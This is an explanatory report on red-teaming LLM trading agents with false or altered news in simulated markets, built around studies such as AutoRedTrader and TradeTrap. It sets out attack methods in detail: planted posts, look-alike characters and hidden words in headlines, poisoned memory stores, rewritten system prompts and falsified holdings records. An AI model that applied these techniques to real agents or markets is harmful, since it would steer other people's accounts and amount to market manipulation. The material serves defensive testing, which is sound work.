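# Automated red-teaming of LLM trading agents with manipulated news in simulated markets

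## Trading agents that read the news, and why they are tested with false news

An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read market data and text and decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and often how much. Automated red-teaming tests such an agent with attacks that another program generates, tries and improves. Here the attacks are manipulated news, which is news that has been altered or invented to change what the agent does. Researchers run the agent through the same simulated trading days twice, once with only genuine news (the clean run) and once with manipulated items mixed in (the attacked run), and then compare the trades.

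Both the research and the products it concerns are new. The first dedicated tests date from the end of 2025. In May 2026 a large American retail broker began letting customers hand an account over to an AI agent, and by the end of September it was offering its own agents.

### One trading day

A trading agent can be simple. The one in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) manages $10,000, follows one stock, and consists of 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model.

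After the market closes, the program collects the day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the number of shares traded. From these and earlier prices it computes indicators, which are formulas that traders use to judge direction and momentum. For instance, a moving average smooths the price over the last 20 or 200 days to show the trend, and the relative strength index compares recent gains with recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100. The program then adds what the account holds, how much it can still spend, and text such as headlines, social media posts and perhaps an analyst's comment.

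All of this goes into one prompt, together with standing instructions. Wang and Saxena instruct the model to follow trends and hold one position at a time. The model returns a short structured record with an action, a number of shares and two exit prices, one to take a profit and one to cap a loss. Ordinary code turns the record into an order. In Wang and Saxena's day-by-day simulation, the order fills at the next available opening price, and the cycle starts again.

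Other agents also have a memory. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a Bitcoin agent with four modules. The perception module turns raw feeds into text the model can use, and the profile module describes the task and the asset. The memory module keeps past news, past market observations and the agent's earlier outputs, and the action module produces the day's decision to buy, sell or hold. An agent of this kind searches its stored items for those closest in meaning to the current question, and only those reach the model. A false item therefore has no effect unless the search picks it up, but after that it can stay in memory and come up again days later.

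Neither design includes a step to check whether a news item is true. That seems to be typical. Wang and Saxena report that none of the 15 academic trading schemes they reviewed both verified where an item came from and checked it against other outlets.

The rest of this report uses several finance terms. A position is the account's current stake in an asset. An agent is long when it owns the asset and gains if the price rises, short when it has sold borrowed shares and gains if the price falls, and flat when it has no position. The output "sell" therefore closes a long agent's position but may open a short one for a flat agent. Cumulative return is the gain or loss since the start, as a percentage of the starting value. Drawdown is the fall from the account's highest value so far. If an account goes from $10,000 to $12,000, drops to $9,000 and ends at $11,000, its cumulative return is 10%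 and its maximum drawdown is 25%. A backtest replays a strategy on historical prices to see how it would have done. The order book is the list of buy and sell orders waiting at an exchange. A large order uses up the best-priced offers and then fills at worse prices, which is one way trading moves a price.

### Red-teaming without a forbidden output

The term red-teaming comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. In computing it means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find the weak points before someone else does. People can do this by hand, but in automated red-teaming a program repeatedly produces an attack, runs it, observes the result and uses it to choose the next attack. AutoRedTrader, for example, rewrites real news, feeds the rewritten items to the agent and then favours the kinds of change that altered earlier trades.

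*Fake News, Real Crashes* fits the definition only in part. Wang and Saxena wrote 62 short texts in advance, and a program then used all or some of them in thousands of trials without changing any. Tests with a fixed set are easier for others to repeat exactly, but they probably understate what a patient attacker could do, because texts that fail are not revised.

Much red-teaming of language models looks for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. The tester can often judge success by reading a single answer. This doesn't work for a trading agent, because the developer allows it to buy, sell or hold, and many owners would want it to sell after bad news. Each trade in the attacked run would look reasonable and come with a reason, so the tester can see the attack's effect only by comparing that run with the clean one.

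Liu and colleagues add two reasons why methods built for jailbreaks carry over badly to trading agents. First, there is no clear rule for deciding when a text counts as an attack. A small change of emphasis, or a different explanation for the same price move, is not illegitimate in itself, and commentary and forecasts rarely have a reference fact to check them against. Second, a changed trade on Monday changes what the agent holds on Tuesday, which affects Tuesday's decision. A method that scores outputs one at a time misses how these effects build up.

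Wang and Saxena's attack, which they call information injection, also differs from prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents that read outside material. Prompt injection places text in the input that tries to give the model new instructions, for example to disregard its earlier ones. Information injection places false evidence in what the agent reads and contains no instructions, so defences that look for command-like text have no such text to detect, and the agent never breaks its own rules.

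If an owner tells an agent to act on news, and the agent reads that a company's chief executive is under arrest, it is doing its job when it sells the stock. The tests are useful even if that trade is not a mistake, because they measure how much control a stranger gains over someone else's account by publishing a few sentences. An agent that ignored all news would be unaffected in every test, but there would be no point in giving it news. A low rate of changed trades is therefore good only if the agent still reacts to real events.

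The market has to be simulated because regulators treat spreading false news to move a price as market manipulation, and a live trial would put other people's money at risk. Wang and Saxena ran their trials on historical data with simulated orders. They posted nothing on social media and targeted no deployed agent.

### From the Associated Press hack to agents in retail accounts

The standard example of false news moving a market predates language-model agents by a decade. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. The market recovered within minutes, after the agency disowned the post.

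Wang and Saxena argue that agents make the 2013 attack easier to repeat. The 2013 attackers needed one trusted account, whereas an agent may read text from many sources that nobody vets. Invented text now costs almost nothing to produce, and no person checks the headline before the agent places an order. If thousands of agents read the same feed and react alike, one post can change many portfolios at once.

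The first two points are hard to dispute. The third depends on the product, as the brokers' pages show. Speed is also less clear-cut. The paper's introduction puts an agent's reasoning time at milliseconds, but the paper later notes that agents that call a model several times can spend minutes on one decision. The last point, about many agents moving together, is assumed rather than measured. As Wang and Saxena note, nobody has published an estimate of how many automated readers took part in the 2013 fall. The hack is good evidence that a false post can move prices, but it provides little evidence about how language models would behave in the same three minutes.

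Retail investors can now run such a program too. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), the American retail broker, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use external services. The customer funds a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in it. At launch, the agent could trade only shares. The customer gets a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

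Two of the sample requests in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a support page, show that reading news is part of the intended use. One has the agent look through news and industry reports to build a portfolio, and the other has it weigh news, social sentiment and recent quotes to make the case for and against a stock. The same page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. The tests simulate these conditions together, with agents that read open text and place orders without confirmation.

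In the last week of September, Robinhood began giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to built-in agents that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models and take instructions in plain English, according to the Fortune report *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for the earlier, more technical version. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day for each of the 150,000 accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

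Besides Robinhood, Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as firms that let users connect agents through MCP. Wang and Saxena also count Interactive Brokers among the firms that followed Robinhood, but the title of the announcement they cite describes its service as "controlled by the client", which may mean it doesn't allow fully autonomous trading.

Whether a person reviews each trade depends on the settings. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for the built-in agents, says that the customer reviews each trade before it goes through and that this setting is on by default. The agents in the tests, by contrast, trade unsupervised. This difference may matter less for Loops, a feature the page marks as coming soon, which would let an agent research and trade continuously or on a schedule. A customer who wants trades made overnight has an obvious motive to switch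 approvals off. Approval also helps only if the customer checks the source, because a person shown a false report as the reason for a proposed sale has much the same problem as the agent.

Customers can choose among several models and write their own instructions, so their agents will not all react identically. Still, the demonstration that Roberts saw offered three models, two of them from the same company. Whether a false post would move a price or only cost a few customers money depends on how alike the agents are, which is an open question.

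### What the rules require of tests

Existing rules for testing trading algorithms were designed for runaway software and overloaded exchanges. The most detailed is the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before deploying or substantially changing an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market to check that it complies with the trading venue's rules, keeps working in stressed markets, and does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm's annual self-assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

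The United States has no single equivalent. The market access rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with exchange access to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous. In 2015, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, recommended testing algorithms before use (Regulatory Notice 15-09), but this guidance adds no new duty.

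None of these texts lists false news as something to test for, though a careful firm could read the European wording on unintended behaviour to include it. Controls on individual orders are unlikely to help, because a sale of 50 shares at the market price looks the same whether the report behind it was true or invented. The European testing rules also bind only investment firms, so they don't cover a private customer who connects an agent to an account.

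Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders. The page for the built-in agents has the same wording. Roberts writes that it is unclear who would be liable if something went wrong.

FINRA's oversight report for 2026 treats AI agents as a new area of risk, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The article lists the dangers of agents that act without approval, exceed what the user intended, make decisions that are hard to follow or leak data. It does not list deception by outside text. FINRA recommends safeguards, tracking of what agents do and human oversight where firms find it necessary. Wang and Saxena add that American lawmakers have begun to press the SEC on how it will supervise trading by agents.

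### The first tests

No rule requires these tests, so they have come from researchers. TradeTrap appeared in December 2025 and disrupted several components of trading agents, including market information, in backtests on American stocks. AutoRedTrader followed in May 2026, the month Robinhood opened its platform to agents. It used 60 days of Bitcoin trading from the spring of 2023 and changed the agent's decisions on 16 of them (26.67%). *Fake News, Real Crashes* came in October 2026. It covered roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks and reported that false information changed 62% of decisions on average, against 14% for prompt injection. The 62% and 26.67% figures do not show which study's attack is stronger, because the studies used different assets, agents and ways of delivering the false items.

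## Deciding what the simulated attacker may touch

Before running anything, a tester has to decide what the simulated attacker can reach. Security researchers call the written answer a threat model, and it lists what the attacker wants, knows and can change. If an agent sells because a stranger posted a false rumour, anyone with an internet connection could have caused the sale. If the tester instead makes it sell by rewriting its instructions, we learn little about rumours, because a real attacker would first have to break into the owner's system.

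The attacker's access can greatly change the score. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of cooperating agents against an attacker who could only plant web content and against one who could tamper with a team member's prompt. On days when the team would otherwise have done something else, planted news produced the attacker's chosen trade about a fifth of the time. Override text in the input of the agent that made the final decision did so more than 95% of the time. Na and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the agents' weak points, because the attackers did not start with the same access.

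An attacker might, in order of increasing access, post in public, alter a headline on its way to the agent, write to the news store the agent searches, change the agent's prompt, or change its internal components. Trading against the agent is hard to place on this scale because it requires money rather than access.

### Posting in public

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena's attacker can only post text where the agent's news collector will find it, for example on X, Reddit or an investor forum. The attacker doesn't know the agent's model or prompt, cannot change its code, and has no capital or broker access. It also cannot take over a major news agency, so it is weaker than the group behind the 2013 Associated Press hack. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly limit the attacker to adding a fixed budget of harmless-looking social media posts.

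A successful attack at this level is the strongest evidence that an agent is exposed, because almost anyone could carry it out. A failed attack is less informative, since someone with more access might still succeed.

Wang and Saxena's program, however, adds the false text directly to the news in the agent's prompt, so each trial begins after the post has got through. In practice, the agent's software would first have to collect a post from an unknown account and select it from everything else published that day. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that a news pipeline may pass on only the top few headlines for each stock. Their list of possible channels also includes fake press-release services and compromised feeds, which require more than a free account. The trials therefore measure what a false post does once the model reads it, but not how often a stranger's post would reach the model, which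 will differ from product to product.

### False evidence and false instructions

Someone who can post can try either prompt injection or information injection. Wang and Saxena distinguish the two with terms from network engineering. Prompt injection attacks the control plane, which is everything that governs how the agent should behave, such as its standing instructions, its role and the rules for using its tools. Information injection attacks the data plane, which is the information the agent works on when it follows those instructions.

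A news-trading agent's instructions amount to "treat news as evidence and act on it", which Wang and Saxena call the agent's input contract. A post that tells the agent to forget its strategy conflicts with those instructions, so the model has a reason to ignore it, whereas a false report fits the contract because the contract doesn't require news to be true. This may be why prompt injection changed far fewer decisions than false information did in Wang and Saxena's tests.

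If the owner added a rule against acting on false news, the model could not apply it from the text alone, because a false report of an arrest can match a genuine one word for word. Wang and Saxena conclude that no defence based only on content can separate the two. A defence must check where the text came from or compare it with the agent's own market data.

I think this conclusion is right for an agent that sees only the text, but an owner could still tighten the contract by requiring two independent outlets to confirm a report before the agent trades on it. A lone false post would then fail the test. The agent would react more slowly to true news, and a determined attacker could plant a second report, but the attack would take more work.

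*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of published agent designs, adds two ways in which attacks differ when the target trades. First, the attacker can profit directly from the market by taking a position before publishing the false report and waiting for agents to react. Second, prompt injection can be subtler against a trading agent than elsewhere, because a small change to a number such as a position limit may be enough, and that is harder to spot than an override of the whole strategy.

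Researchers use "prompt injection" for attacks that need very different kinds of access. Na and colleagues append instructions to Reddit posts, which an outsider could do by writing their own posts. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for directly rewriting the agent's standing instructions, which requires access to the operator's system. Success rates for prompt injection are therefore hard to compare without knowing which of these the testers did.

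### Altering a headline on its way to the agent

An attacker who can alter genuine news doesn't need to find readers for an invented story. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) studied this case using edits that people cannot see. Their attacker is outside the trading system, knows one stock that it trades, and can alter that stock's headlines on a single day. The attacker could be a rogue editor or someone who intercepts headlines between the publisher and the trading system. The attacker cannot alter prices or the body of the article.

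The language model has a smaller role in the attacked system than in a full trading agent. It matches each headline to a company and scores the headline's tone from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The program averages the scores for each stock and smooths them over seven days. A separate neural network forecasts the next day's price from past prices. A formula combines this forecast with the tone score, and the program buys, sells short or stays in cash depending on the total.

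Rizvani and colleagues gave the system $1 million to trade ten large American stocks in a simulation that ran from February 2024 to April 2025 and included trading costs. The system gained 19.22% in the clean run, using FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial text, to read the news. The price forecaster alone, without news, gained 7.9%.

They tried two kinds of edit:

- **Altered names.** The attacker replaces letters in the company's name with look-alikes that a computer treats as different characters. A reader sees the usual name, but the model no longer recognises the company, so the headline doesn't count towards that stock. This edit adds no false information and only hides true news from the system.
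- **Hidden words.** The attacker adds negative words that a web page doesn't display but that remain in the text the model receives. Good news then tends to score as bad.

The simulation ran for each combination of stock, day and edit, about 8,000 in all. FinBERT failed to match 99% of the headlines with altered names, and hidden words reversed the tone score of 65.6% of headlines. Over the 14 months, the average return was 3.67 percentage points lower with altered names and 3.18 points lower with hidden words.

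The paper's best-known figure, a 17.7-point loss, comes from the worst single case, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. The abstract calls this a reduction in annual returns, but the experiments measure the return over the whole 14 months. An attack on Nvidia headlines one day later raised the return by 4.58 points.

One day of altered headlines can have a large effect because a changed trade carries over to later days, so the final gain or loss depends heavily on what the market happened to do next. The averages are therefore a much better guide than the worst case. They would be easier to interpret alongside runs with harmless one-day changes, which would show how far the result moves without any attack.

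The choice of model mattered too. Of the ten models in the results (nine in the abstract), OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was the least vulnerable. Altered names affected its system on only 8.3% of days and cost at most 2.0 points. With GPT-5, a newer model, they affected 44.5% of days, and with FinBERT every day. But o3 earned less than FinBERT in the clean run (16.8% against 19.2%), so an owner who chose between the two on past returns alone would have picked the more vulnerable system.

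A success in this test shows that the software passes text to the model without cleaning it properly. Rizvani and colleagues found that, of four popular programs for collecting web text, only one removed hidden words and none converted look-alike characters by default. This weakness is easier to repair than the one that information injection exploits. In their tests, a small filter that restored the original letters defeated every altered name, although an attacker could switch to look-alikes that the filter doesn't cover. Such a filter wouldn't help against a false report written in ordinary, visible words.

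It's less clear how many traders face this attacker. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, and 24 of them thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. But that question covered manipulated news in general, and 16 of the 27 said outside data providers prepare the news their industry uses. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely. The attack seems a better fit for traders who collect headlines from the web themselves.

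### Writing to the news store

Agents with memory search a store of saved items, so an attacker who can write to the store can plant false material for them to find later. Wang and Saxena treat this as a stronger attack than posting because it requires write access to a curated collection. The access an attacker needs depends on how items enter the store. If the program saves everything from an open feed, posting is enough. If a vendor or an employee selects the items, the attacker has to get false material past them or break into the system.

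AutoRedTrader skips this step and puts its altered news straight into the store. For each genuine item, the program tries to produce one altered version that passes its quality checks, and it injects new items every day of the 60-day test. The store could therefore contain nearly as many altered items as genuine ones. A successful attack shows that the agent's search picks up altered items and that they change its trades, but not that an outsider could get that many of them into the store.

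A threat model should therefore specify where the attacker can make changes, how much they can change, and for how long. An agent that withstands a single false item may still fail when half of what it reads is false. Rizvani and colleagues let the attacker change one day of headlines about one stock. Na and colleagues replace one article in ten by default.

### The prompt access in AutoRedTrader

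In AutoRedTrader, Liu and colleagues alter the news and also add text to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request. This text pushes the agent towards one of five biases from behavioural finance: overconfidence, loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), anchoring (relying too much on an initial figure), herding and confirmation bias. The program chooses overconfidence more often when the agent has been making money, and loss aversion more often when it has been losing money.

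In their formal description, Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can write to some part of what the agent reads besides the news, such as the system prompt. But they present the result as a measure of how subtle misinformation affects trading agents, and someone who can only publish news cannot edit a system prompt.

An agent told to overestimate its own judgement may trade differently on the same news. The paper's formulas for the clean and attacked runs both omit this bias text, so they don't show whether the clean run included it. If the clean run didn't, the bias text alone may have caused some of the 16 changed decisions in the 60-day test.

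Liu and colleagues also ran the attack without the bias step. This version changed 14 decisions (23.33%), compared with 16 (26.67%) for the full attack, so altered news seems to account for most of the effect. The lower figure is the better one to quote for a news-only attacker, though a difference of two days out of 60 could easily be chance.

Even the lower figure, 23.33%, doesn't cleanly measure what an attacker could do with news alone. In the full attack, the program also passes the chosen bias to the step that rewrites the news. Removing the bias may therefore have made the false news less effective as well as protecting the prompt, which would make the figure too low. The figure could also be too high, because this version still uses feedback on which kinds of edit changed the agent's earlier decisions, and an outsider could rarely see those decisions. Removing all feedback while keeping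 the bias text gave 13 changed decisions, and the paper reports no version without both. The missing experiment would use the biases to shape the news, leave the system prompt unchanged and withhold the agent's results from the attacker.

When the simulated attacker has access to the prompt, a successful attack proves that whoever edits the instructions can steer the agent. This is unsurprising, but it matters to an owner who worries about a dishonest employee or a stolen login, or who copies a prompt from the internet without reading it closely.

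### Changing the agent's internal components

TradeTrap covers much of the range in one set of experiments. Yan and colleagues divide a trading agent into four components. Market intelligence gathers prices and news, strategy formulation turns them into a plan, portfolio and ledger handling tracks what the agent owns, and trade execution places the orders.

The experimenters tested two kinds of agent. An adaptive agent lets the language model choose which tools to use and when, whereas a procedural agent goes through fixed analysis, decision and execution stages. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. The simulation replayed prices from 1 to 31 October, without fees or other trading costs, and the experimenters disturbed one thing at a time.

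The table shows the total return for the month, first in the clean run and then with the disturbance.

| What Yan and colleagues disturbed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| News and social media posts | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with false news (no matching clean run) |
| Standing instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Saved record of past trades | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
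| Current holdings, as reported to the agent | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The first row is the closest to a public attacker. Yan and colleagues left prices alone and supplied coordinated false stories of crises and breakthroughs. The adaptive agent returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news. Genuine news also led the agent to concentrate its holdings more, with almost 80% of its money in a single stock at one point, compared with a peak of 39% without news.

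The paper concludes that the procedural agent resisted false news better, partly because its 5.83% return was close to its clean result. I'm not convinced, because the agent's clean return was 0.91% or 0.99% in the paper's other experiments. The false-news experiment lists no clean run of its own, so it's unclear how much false news changed the agent's return. The agent did keep its money spread across more stocks, which would limit the damage from any one false story.

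In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the service that gave the adaptive agent its prices and posts with a fake one. The fake service reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had fallen by about 60%, and the agent bought both. The next day it reported a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent did nothing, because it reasoned as if it still owned the nine Apple shares it had just sold. Unlike an attacker who can only post, one who controls the data service can make false prices match false news, which leaves the agent nothing to check the news against.

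Rewriting the standing instructions to reverse key signals affected the two agents very differently. The adaptive agent went from 47 trades to 391 and at one point had nearly all its money in one stock. The procedural agent lost about a third of a percentage point, or $17 on a $5,000 account, which is too little to conclude much from a single month.

The experimenters added realistic fake trades to the saved record. Both agents then planned around shares they didn't own, and earned less. The losses built up gradually, so an owner could easily have blamed them on a poor month.

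The attack in the last row changed only what the agent saw when it looked up its own holdings. The procedural agent always saw a chosen stock listed as a holding, so it kept selling. It soon ran out of its own shares and began selling borrowed ones in a rising market, losing 61% of its money. The adaptive agent always saw the stock listed as *not* held, so it kept buying. Since the price was rising, it made more than in the clean run. The attacker had taken control of both agents, but anyone who looked only at returns would have counted the second attack as a failure.

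These two results show that the agent needs a trustworthy record of its holdings, and that nothing in the tested setup compared the reported holdings with the real ones or stopped the orders. An owner would be right to fix that. But the results are little evidence of how language models handle news, because an ordinary trading program with no language model would also keep buying if its records always showed that it owned nothing. The 61% loss is therefore not an estimate of what a false headline could do.

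Na and colleagues make a similar criticism, pointing out that TradeTrap's attacks assume access to the agent's tool servers and to the interface that reports its holdings. In TradeTrap, Yan and colleagues name trade execution as a fourth target and mention delayed orders and misused tools as possible attacks, but they report no experiment on it.

### Trading against the agent

An attacker with money can influence an agent without sending it any text, because every order can move the price a little and the agent reads prices. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) tested this before trading agents based on language models became common. It targeted programs that had learned to trade by trial and error, with profit as the reward. The attacker was another trading program in the same simulated market, with no special access to its victims.

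Averaged over three versions of the market, the attack reduced a basic agent's potential profit by 139.4%, turning it into a loss. It reduced the profit of a combination of several agents by 93.7%, and the profit of an industrial partner's trading software by 85.5%. The attacker also spent less than its victims.

If an attack of this kind succeeds, it proves that the victim reacts to prices in a way that others can exploit. The attack requires a market in which orders move prices, so a tester cannot run it on a replay of recorded prices like TradeTrap's. Wang and Saxena note in their review that trades in a thinly traded stock can create a sudden price shock, just as false news can. Against an agent that reads news, an attacker could presumably combine the two, so that the price seems to confirm the story.

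## Modelling the market as a partially observable decision problem

A trader cannot directly see whether a market is heading up or down and must infer it from prices and news, either of which can mislead. A standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Liu and colleagues use to describe the simulation in AutoRedTrader. With this model, a tester can state exactly which part of the agent's environment an attack changes.

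Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain the model with the example of a robot in a large office building where many corridors look alike. The robot can't tell where it is from one look, so it has to combine what it sees now with a record of its earlier moves and sightings. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the true state. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

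### The parts of the model

| Part | Meaning | In a trading test |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Everything that affects what happens next | Whether the market is rising or falling, current prices, the agent's cash and holdings |
| Actions (A) | What the agent can do | Buy, sell or hold |
| Transitions (T) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | How the market moves by the next day, and how an order changes the account |
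| Observations (Ω) | What the agent can see | Prices, indicators, news and the account record |
| Observation probabilities (O) | How likely each observation is in each state | How often bad news appears in a falling market, and how often in a rising one |
| Reward (R) | The immediate gain from an action in a state | The day's profit or loss |
| Discount factor (γ) | How much a reward counts if it comes one step later | How much tomorrow's profit counts compared with today's |

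The agent usually sees some of the state, such as its own holdings. The market's direction is hidden.

Kaelbling and colleagues treat gathering information as an action like any other, so their robot can stop to read a sign. AutoRedTrader's agent can only buy, sell or hold, so it cannot look for a second report before it trades. Holding is the closest it can get to gathering information, since more news will arrive by the next day, but an agent that already owns the asset can lose money while it waits.

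### Updating a belief

The agent cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In the model, a correctly computed belief contains everything useful from the agent's past observations and actions, so the agent doesn't need to store that history.

To update its belief, the agent first allows for how the state may have changed since the last observation. It then multiplies the probability of each state by how likely the new observation would be in that state. Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In symbols:

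b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old belief in state s, b′(s′) is the new belief in state s′, a is the last action and o is the new observation. The sum covers every state the market could have been in before. Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of observing o, and dividing by it rescales the new beliefs so that they sum to 1.

Suppose that a market is equally likely to be rising or falling and keeps the same direction all day. A price signal that is right 60% of the time points to a rise, which lifts the agent's belief in a rise from 50% to 60%. Then a news item reports a fall. If the agent assumes that news is right 80% of the time, it expects to see such a report 20% of the time in a rising market and 80% of the time in a falling one. The table shows the calculation for this agent and for one that assumes news is right only 55% of the time.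 The calculation assumes that errors in the price signal and errors in the news are unrelated.

| Assumed accuracy of news | Weight for a rise | Weight for a fall | Belief in a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.060 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.160 | 27% |
| 55% | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.135 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.110 | 55% |

The trusting agent now considers a fall much more likely and would probably sell, while the sceptical agent has hardly changed its view. But scepticism is a disadvantage on ordinary days. If a genuine item had reported a rise, the trusting agent's belief in a rise would have gone up to 86% and the sceptical agent's only to 65%.

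An attacker who plants a false report of a fall changes only one of the agent's observations, while the market's direction and the price signal stay the same. The agent errs because it applies the 80% figure for genuine news to an invented report.

An agent that knew how often it was under attack could correct for it. Suppose an attacker replaces one news item in five with a report of a fall, whatever the market is doing. Reports of a fall then appear 36% of the time in a rising market and 84% of the time in a falling one, so the same two signals leave the agent's belief in a rise at 39%, compared with 27% without the correction. Reports of a rise keep their full weight because this attacker never plants one. But an owner rarely knows the attack rate or the attacker's aim, so any such correction is a guess.

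The attack's effect also depends on whether the attacker replaces genuine news or adds to it. If a genuine report of a rise remains next to the false report of a fall, the two cancel out and the agent's belief stays at 60%. AutoRedTrader adds altered items and leaves the originals in the store, so its effect depends largely on which of them the agent's search returns.

### What stands in for a belief

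An LLM trading agent uses whatever its prompt contains about the past in place of the belief. Its training and instructions determine how strongly it reacts to each kind of evidence. It doesn't do the arithmetic above, keeps no table of probabilities, and receives no figure for the accuracy of news.

Wang and Saxena's agent bases each decision only on that day's market data and text. Kaelbling and colleagues call it naive to act on the latest observation alone, because their robot would then do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike. The trading agent does have some information about the past, because its moving averages summarise months of prices and its account record shows what it owns. But it keeps no earlier news, so yesterday's false headline can affect today's decision only through a trade the agent has already made.

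Models also differ in how they weigh conflicting evidence. AutoRedTrader takes its agent from *INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark paper that describes one such conflict. On 5 March 2021, the agent's memory was positive about Tesla overall, but the share price was falling sharply. The agent consistently chose to sell when it used GPT-4 or o1, drawing on recent prices and its own earlier reflections. Its decision varied between repeated trials when it used Qwen2.5-72B or DeepSeek-67B. The stronger models behaved as if they gave prices more weight, but a tester cannot measure that weight directly.

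A tester sees only the action, and the same shift in evidence may change one agent's action but not another's. A small shift is enough to make an agent sell if its belief is already close to the point where it would. This may help explain why one of Wang and Saxena's attacks, a fake panel of indicators, changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold but only 12% when it was about to buy.

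### How AutoRedTrader's agent remembers

InvestorBench extends the earlier *FinMem* agent (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which traded single stocks and sorted its memories by how long they were likely to stay useful. AutoRedTrader inherits this design, and false items enter through the perception module in the same form as genuine ones.

FinMem's profile module also sets the agent's attitude to risk. The agent can start out seeking risk and switch to avoiding it when its return over a short period, such as three days, falls below zero. A false news item that causes a loss could therefore change the agent's instructions on later days. Liu and colleagues don't mention this switch, so their agent may not have it.

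The memory module has a working memory and a long-term store. In working memory, a language model summarises each incoming document and labels it as positive, neutral or negative. The store keeps the summary, which may omit wording that would have made a careful reader suspicious. Working memory also takes in recent price moves and produces reflections. An immediate reflection gives the day's decision, the reason for it, and the ID numbers of the memories that influenced it most. An extended reflection reviews several days of prices, returns and reasons.

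The long-term store has three layers. Each item starts with an importance score of 40, 60 or 80, which shrinks daily at a rate that depends on the layer. FinMem deletes an item when this score falls below 5 or when the item becomes too old for its layer. The last column below gives the resulting lifetimes for an item whose score never gets a boost.

| Layer | Usual contents | Importance kept each day | Lifetime without a boost |
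|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Daily news | 90% | 20–27 days |
| Intermediate | Quarterly company reports | 96.7% | 62–83 days |
| Deep | Annual reports and extended reflections | 98.8% | 173–230 days |

Yu and colleagues give longer lifetimes of 30, 90 and 365 days, but these don't match their own starting scores and rates.

To make a decision, the agent searches each layer and passes the highest-ranked items to the model. The ranking adds up each item's scores for recency, importance and relevance. To measure relevance, the program converts the item and the agent's question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar they are. This method, called semantic retrieval, finds items about the right subject even if they use different words, but it doesn't check whether they are true, so a false report about Bitcoin can score as high for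 relevance as a genuine one.

During the full attack, 69% of the items that the agent retrieved were manipulated. AutoRedTrader keeps only altered items that stay close in meaning to their originals, so both versions should rank about equally in the agent's search. If the store held at most one altered version of each genuine item, the search must have favoured the altered ones, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why.

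FinMem also assigns starting importance scores at random. A new item in the shallow layer has an 80% chance of a starting score of 40, a 15% chance of 60 and a 5% chance of 80, whatever its content. The agent can therefore retrieve different items and make different trades in two runs on identical news. A tester who uses this design should give each genuine item the same starting score in the clean and attacked runs.

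### How one false item can last

In the POMDP, an observation updates the belief once, and its effect then fades. Suppose the market in the earlier example has a 10% chance of changing direction each day. If the false report has pushed belief in a rise down to 27%, that belief climbs to 32% by the next day and 43% after five days, even without new evidence.

An agent with a searchable memory may retrieve the same report again. If it gave the report full weight again the next day, its belief in a rise would fall from 32% to 10%. A model may discount an old item because of its date, but the design does not ensure this. Under FinMem's settings, an agent can keep retrieving a false item from the shallow layer for about three weeks.

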